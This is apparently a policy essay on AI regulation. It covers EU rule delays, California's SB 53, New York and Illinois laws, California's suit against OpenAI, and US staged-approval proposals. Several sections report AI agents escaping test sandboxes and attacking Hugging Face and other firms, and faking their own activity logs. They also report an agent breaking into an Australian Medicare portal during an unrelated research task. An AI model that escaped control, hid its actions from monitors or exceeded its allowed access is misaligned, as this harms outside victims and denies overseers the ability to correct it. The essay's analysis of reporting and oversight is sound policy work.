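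But many companies also lobbied for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that "there is no stop the clock", but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. The US government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules at the time. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the changes. Companies also had some influence over the standards whose absence justified the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of the main AI standards committee and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. Companies employ many of the people who understand these systems, so the committee's makeup is not evidence that they held up the standards deliberately.

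The missing standards were a real problem, but they don't explain the whole package. The Commission also proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk duties, although registration needs no technical standard. Reporting serious incidents doesn't need one either, but the postponement in effect also delays those reports for high-risk systems.

The EU could have delayed only the duties that depended on standards and started collecting registrations and incident reports in August 2026. By December 2027 it would have had 16 months of evidence about how AI behaves in recruitment and lending. Instead it has chosen to wait while arranging to learn little, which was the most expensive option in the worked example on waiting. Lawmakers acted prematurely when they gave one start date to duties that needed different amounts of preparation. Industry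 pressure probably helps explain why they then postponed so many of those duties together.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Omnibus made one part of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI apps that "undress" people in photographs without their consent and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This is a substantive rule, and lawmakers had plenty of evidence for it.

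Some of that evidence had been available for years. An app called DeepNude became notorious in June 2019, and its maker withdrew it within days. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 local girls. Three months later, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's original list of banned practices and left such apps off it. For deepfakes in general, the Act required only labels.

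The Commission's draft of the Omnibus didn't contain a ban either. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Parliament and the member states added the ban in the following months.

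The ban came about 11 months after the Grok scandal but more than seven years after DeepNude. A government that says it is waiting for evidence may not act until there is a scandal, even if the evidence already exists. The pictures from Almendralejo had shown what the apps did and whom they hurt before the Grok scandal.

The ban was an easier case than most. Each picture harms an identifiable person, so nobody has to estimate the probability of harm. Faking nude photographs took skill before AI, but the apps let schoolchildren do it in seconds. The ban also prevents very few defensible uses. Few of these points apply to the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, and a government can't wait for thousands of examples of those.

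### From an expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise the state on AI. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Arvind Narayanan.

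Bommasani and colleagues accepted several kinds of evidence besides observed harm, including simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries. They considered the science of AI evaluation too immature to insist on randomised trials, as is possible in medicine. They took no position on any bill, and recommended rules that would produce better evidence for later decisions.

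The report's motto was "trust but verify". AI companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their precautions and then makes them disclose enough for others to check those precautions. The report recommended public information about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harm after release.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, under way. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the state's report, he announced amendments that turned it into a disclosure bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer was also a lead writer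 of the state's report.

The report had called third-party evaluations a key instrument, but SB 53 doesn't require any. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The final law also applies its heaviest duties to fewer companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version with a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, which the final law raised to $500 million.

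### What each duty is meant to reveal

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to assess the risk and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

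Large frontier developers in California must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no standard for the framework. According to the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. The lack of a standard makes the duty weak, but it also let the law take effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU was still waiting for its standards.

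A framework gives outsiders something to compare with a company's behaviour. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law (Fortune, 2026). The group could allege a violation only because SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But OpenAI wrote that framework itself, and a company can avoid such disputes by promising less or writing more vaguely.

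Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office could then notice if several companies were having the same problem. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, but a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law partly closes this gap by requiring the published framework to cover internal use.

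The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, although the office must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, and publishing some reports could help attackers. But the scheme only works if officials understand the reports, because outside researchers can't point out what officials miss.

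Whistleblower protection is meant to reveal what a company omits from its reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving messages for one another might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not necessarily those who report a danger.

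Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and only the attorney general can bring a case. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also object that the law doesn't cover disinformation, discrimination, or the systems governments use to profile people. These harms are real, but they call for different rules, and a law about catastrophes doesn't have to deal with them.

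### The first year of the California law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest assessment so far. It describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma because the law collects evidence for later policies instead of fixing those policies now. It also says that several hypothetical risks, such as models breaking into outside databases, have become documented in the year since the law passed.

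Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but say California still needs more organisations that can evaluate models and check companies' claims. They say the state must also make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and might then improve very quickly. Some basic questions are still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

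Several of the people who wrote the assessment helped create what they assessed. Singer led both the assessment and the writing of the 2025 report, which Cuéllar co-led before joining Anthropic. Another of the writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. They know the law unusually well, but people who had no part in it should assess it too.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The EU's trouble with standards supports this view. But disclosure still has to reveal the right facts, and the attack on Hugging Face was a hard test of whether it does.

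### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the remaining category, which has three conditions, could apply.

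- The model must use deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside an evaluation meant to draw out that behaviour.
- The incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the condition about deception now looks much easier to meet.

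Journalists and lawyers have read the condition about evaluations differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the condition. Theirs seems the better reading, because the exclusion covers only evaluations that set out to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

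The condition about catastrophic risk is the main obstacle. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost little falls far short of 50 deaths, even if it showed that hundreds of agents could mount an attack without anyone telling them to. Reasonable officials could disagree about this, but Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the state judged the incident's severity before it could read the most important evidence. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events. Reports are supposed to supply that evidence, so a law shouldn't make companies or officials judge severity first.

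A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services answered that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But an incident report under these laws needs little more than a date and a short summary, so a lower threshold would add very little work for companies. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures that come close to causing harm, and would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. They would let an agency adjust the definition as it learns, and let companies file routine reports on a schedule so that staff can deal with the emergency first.

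Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible but uncertain. The vetoed bill's definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only where this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

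### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, but the Australian government didn't find out about this intrusion for almost three months.

The agent had been researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could send commands to the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agent read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging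 Face, this one had a task that did not call for hacking.

Emails that the government later gave to parliament show where the time went.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
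| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the national cybersecurity centre learns of it | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its message at 2.42 am to a mailbox for tips from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese called the incident "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and how OpenAI had told his government. The criticism is fair, but his officials then took nine days to tell his office.

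A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the 97-day delay. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of recording the incident, it would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI had recorded anything, and a deadline that runs from discovery has no effect on a company that hasn't looked for incidents. A duty to monitor agents while they work would have helped more, because OpenAI found this breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack.

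SB 53 would probably not have required a report here either, because the agent injured nobody and it would be hard to argue that it had shown an increased risk of catastrophe. Even if SB 53 had required one, OpenAI would have reported to a California office, which would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government. Australia has since ordered a review of how it handles such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

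Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its own models' break-ins. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the attack became known months later because Reuters reported it. In all these cases, the public learned of the incident from a company that chose to disclose it, a victim or a journalist. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the state may have received some that the public doesn't know about.

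### New York and Illinois

Two more states have copied much of California's law, though neither version was in force when these incidents happened. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's law cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, in which each state adds something to the last. KPMG (2026) shows that they match closely, down to the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

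Matching laws are cheaper to follow because a company can write one framework for all three states. But New York and Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. Arguably, none of the three laws would have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, so New York's shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference. If one state had used a broader definition, the others could have seen whether it produced useful warnings or mostly unimportant reports.

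Illinois has added independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a first for a state. New York lawmakers had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the rest of the industry's campaign against the bill. The audits and the duty on large developers to have a framework both begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

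Auditors will check whether a company has kept to its own framework. They won't judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer with modest promises can pass easily. But California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies before the attack, and an auditor with access to the company's records might have noticed. To help, a yearly audit would have had to fall within the roughly two months between the agents' first messages to one another and the attack.

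### California's suit against OpenAI

Since SB 53 hadn't made OpenAI report the attack, California turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

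The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and its testing environment.

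OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, during the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, so about two thirds were missing from the public record. The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and many may have been trivial. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public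 information and redacted messages.

Liability has an advantage over SB 53 here because lawmakers didn't have to predict this kind of accident. But the state could act only after agents had attacked an outside company, and it is still seeking facts that a broader reporting duty might have given it in the summer. The claim about misleading the public also depends on what OpenAI had promised. A developer that had said nothing about its safeguards would be harder to sue on that ground. This would reward silence if SB 53 didn't require large developers to publish a framework.

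The fines may matter less than the other remedies. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

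More importantly, the state has asked the court to order OpenAI to end the practices that endanger the public. A judge might then have to decide how securely a developer must isolate the models it tests, a question on which California's legislature has set no rule. The order would bind only OpenAI, although models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside companies' systems. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out therefore has some merit, even if the state proves everything it alleges.

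## Staged approval for advanced AI, judged against the earlier records

California's lawsuit could change how one company tests its models, but several proposals in Washington would bind every large developer. Most of these proposals borrow from staged approval. Regulators of cars, loans and medicines have learned which parts of that approach work, and the table compares their experience with the record on AI.

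| Case | What each stage exposes | Baseline | Who holds the data | Time to evidence | Can permission narrow? | When evidence was late or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vehicle permits | Road users, first with a driver on board, then without | Human crash rates | Companies, with some checks from police and federal reports | Weeks for injury crashes, years for deaths | Yes, by road, speed, weather and fleet size | The state suspended Cruise after 22 days and barred Waymo from freeways only |
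| UK financial sandbox | A limited number of customers | Usually none | Firms and the FCA, in confidence | About six months | Yes, by number and type of customer | Failed tests mostly stayed private |
| US early drug approval | Patients with serious diseases | A placebo or the usual treatment | Companies and the FDA | About three years for a cancer drug, eight for Makena | Yes, by approved use, though doctors can prescribe more widely | The FDA took four years to remove Makena after its trial failed |
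| Tests by AI developers | Nobody if isolation works, outside companies if it fails | Novices with only the internet in one trial, none in most tests | Developers | Eight weeks of laboratory work and six months to publish, for the Boston trial | Yes if the developer runs the model, no for open weights | Anthropic added safeguards without proof, while OpenAI missed warnings and restarted its tests |
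| EU high-risk rules | Everyone a system affects, with no stages | No numerical standard | Companies | Duties start in December 2027 or later | Authorities can restrict or withdraw a product | Standards ran late, so the EU postponed the duties |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with no stages | None | Developers and one state office | 15 days after a company discovers a reportable incident | There is no permit to narrow | The state decided that the Hugging Face attack needed no report |

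Judging by these records, a proposal for AI should limit who is exposed at first, require evidence by a set date and let officials reverse an approval. It should also give officials a source of facts other than the company, which California found it needed after the Cruise crash.

### If-then commitments and how companies loosened them

Under the simplest proposal, developers decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Holden Karnofsky described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote at the Carnegie Endowment before he joined Anthropic. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to stop users from getting that guidance,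 even by trickery, and protect the model from theft. A developer whose models never become that capable loses very little.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Two leading developers have since given themselves more discretion. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Both companies were worried about competitors. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. But commitments that make exceptions for competition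 are weakest during a race, when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

Companies also choose different triggers for safeguards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's framework required a model to have every capability needed for a threat before safeguards applied, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model has only some of them. One company could therefore halt a release while another goes ahead with a similar model.

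An if-then commitment can limit exposure, as it did for Claude Opus 4, and a company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards later. It is weaker on evidence, because the company judges its own tests and can amend the policy afterwards. A drug company with early approval must at least send its confirmatory results to the FDA.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation too, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for it. Developers would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) compares these evaluators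 to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators.

The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. He also wants a qualified agency to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Parekh says the two powers together come close to a licence to train.

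The most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

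This wait restricts the developer more than its customers. Unless the government blocked the release, Anthropic could sell a new model on the first day and would only have to keep it out of its own capabilities research. Users might then find a fault before the model helped design its successor. The public would bear some of the risk during the wait, whereas in California's system a company's own test drivers go first.

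Sixty days is enough time for some useful tests. The novices in Boston worked for eight weeks, and an exercise in which experts use a model for 16 hours takes much less. But a fixed wait ends even if the tests have settled nothing, unless the agency acts to extend it. The FDA can require that a confirmatory study be under way before approval, and a similar requirement could improve the AI rule. A developer would have to show, on the day the wait begins, that evaluators have the model and that the tests have a believable finishing date.

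Some critics think the plan would hardly slow anyone down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In the group's model, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

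The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That reasoning is convincing even for someone who doubts the forecasts. The two sets of figures come from the same speculative model, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a wait of the length he suggests would not by itself provide that extra time. Anthropic has also put off training its next model, but Lifland estimates that a six-week delay of this kind would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued.

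Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher and compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If he is right about the danger, staged approval is the wrong tool because even the first stage could be fatal. It makes more sense for someone who expects warnings before a catastrophe and wants time to notice them.

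### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have gone beyond an outline to write legislation. According to ArcaMax, Obernolte released a 269-page draft on AI in June 2026, days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a separate bill on catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

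The bill's duties grow with the developer.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
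- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a developer must hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether its precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months.

Unlike Illinois's auditors, the verifiers could conclude that a company's framework was poor even if the company had followed it perfectly. They would also examine how the company uses models internally. If they found that an earlier favourable judgment no longer held, they would have seven days to tell the government.

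The bill also improves on SB 53's definition of an incident by including "loss of control" of a model, even if no one was hurt and the risk of catastrophe had not increased. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of tracing it to its own agents, although the bill doesn't define loss of control and the company might have disputed that the term applied.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, much as the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer that said it had met them. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

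But the threshold for these orders is far higher than the DMV's. Officials barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt. Under the bill, the Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified while it was happening. The bill also makes these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill needs a lower level of order for a developer whose agents keep escaping from tests but don't yet threaten a catastrophe.

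The evidence could arrive late too. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year to hire one, starting when the first verifier with room for a client was licensed, and the first report could take another six months. Even if that licence was issued on the day the rules came out, two years might pass between the law and the first report. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire a verifier would never start. The EU made a similar mistake when it tied its high-risk duties to standards that nobody had written. However, the bill's incident reports and emergency orders do not depend on verifiers.

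The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the 10²⁶ threshold counts later modifications as well as the original training. That is sensible, because developers now do much of their work on a model after the first run. But the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned they might when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

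### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants AI models checked before release. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six principles she published on 7 October. Experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable safety standards. No covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them, and testing would continue after release. The catastrophic risks she lists include AI agents that escape from secure test environments.

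Of the four proposals, Cantwell's would limit the public's exposure most, since nobody outside the company gets a covered model until it passes. The record also supports her promise of continuous testing over a single approval, because Cruise and Waymo had both reached the last stage before their worst faults appeared.

California can judge a car by how it drove in earlier stages, but an auditor can't confirm that a model meets a standard until that standard has been written. Cantwell could avoid a delay like the EU's by starting with standards that engineers can already write, such as how to isolate a model during a hacking test, and adding measures of dangerous capability later. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her document as principles for Congress, so lawmakers would still have to settle deadlines, penalties and what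 happens when a model fails after release.

Requiring an audit before release can also prevent people from gathering evidence that only comes from use. A framework with no stage between laboratory testing and full public release would repeat the single yes-or-no decision that Eichler and colleagues criticised in drug licensing. Auditors could instead approve a release to a few hundred vetted organisations first, much as Anthropic already does with its Mythos models.

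### Where the comparison with cars and medicines fails

Nobody can recall open weights the way a drug company can recall its stock. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report but no approval. A later emergency order would bind the developer and people working with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded the weights. Cantwell proposes special standards for open models. The decision to release the weights is the last stage for these models, so any limited trial has to come before it, while the developer still runs the model on its own computers.

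Cars and drugs also do most of their harm after regulators allow them on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan both cover internal use for this reason. Cantwell's standards would also apply to development, but her audit would come before release, too late to have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

A third difference is the lack of a baseline. Regulators can compare robotaxis with human drivers and a new drug with a placebo, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no usual rate to compare against. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability into account. As an invented example, if a model brings benefits worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An official who estimates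 the chance at 0.2% would easily approve the model, while one who estimates it at 20% would find the expected harm to be ten times the benefit.

The bill leaves verifiers to solve this problem. Each applicant for a licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and officials must judge every part of the plan adequate. This could encourage better methods, but it could also produce licensed organisations with impressive procedures and no reliable way to estimate the number the law requires. Verifiers could more easily answer direct questions, such as whether novices do better with the model than without it, or whether agents can escape a particular test environment.

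### How far models move during a wait

AI also changes faster than the products in the other records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and METR uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year.

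| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's trial wait | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months, the longest gap between verifiers' reports | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 9 months, about the time from Claude Opus 4's release to the Boston results | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| 2 years, a fairly quick confirmatory study | 6.7 | about 100 times |

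These figures cover mostly software tasks, and a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The pace could also change, particularly if AI does more of the research. But the table gives a rough idea of which evidence can arrive before a model is outdated. Results that arrive within a 60 to 90 day wait still describe a model close to the current one. A two-year study, which would be quick for a medicine, would describe a model that was no longer advanced by the time the results came out.

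Long studies can still show how people misuse AI, whether a safeguard works and how well short tests predicted what happened. Regulators could apply those findings to later models, just as they learned from a trial of one HIV drug how far to trust a blood test for the next. But they can't use a two-year study to decide whether to release the model it examined.

AI is also changing so fast that a statute that fixes the tests would soon be out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The FRONTIER Act has officials review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but at the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double more than three times between reviews. An agency that could update its tests several times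 a year would be better suited to AI, as long as it had to publish the changes.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The worry is that leading companies want rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that his calls for regulation have drawn this accusation before, and says Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit.

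Whom the rules cover matters more than his sincerity. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The spending thresholds largely support this, because a start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI would only have to report on its models and incidents. Anthropic's own wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same test would restrain the leader but not a company that was catching up. Neither rule looks like a good way to keep rivals out, though requiring a licence to train models might be one if the agency were slow or the fees were high.

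A greater danger is that developers will capture the inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this concern about an earlier blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which assumes that private assessors will emerge. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The same argument applies to the FRONTIER Act, because a verifier with one or two clients could hardly afford to lose one, even under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

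Other proposals offer developers legal protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that those developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Amodei rejects this kind of exchange. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with his view that following the rules should not shield a company from being sued. California's case against OpenAI supports them, since existing law applied to an accident that SB 53's drafters had not planned for.

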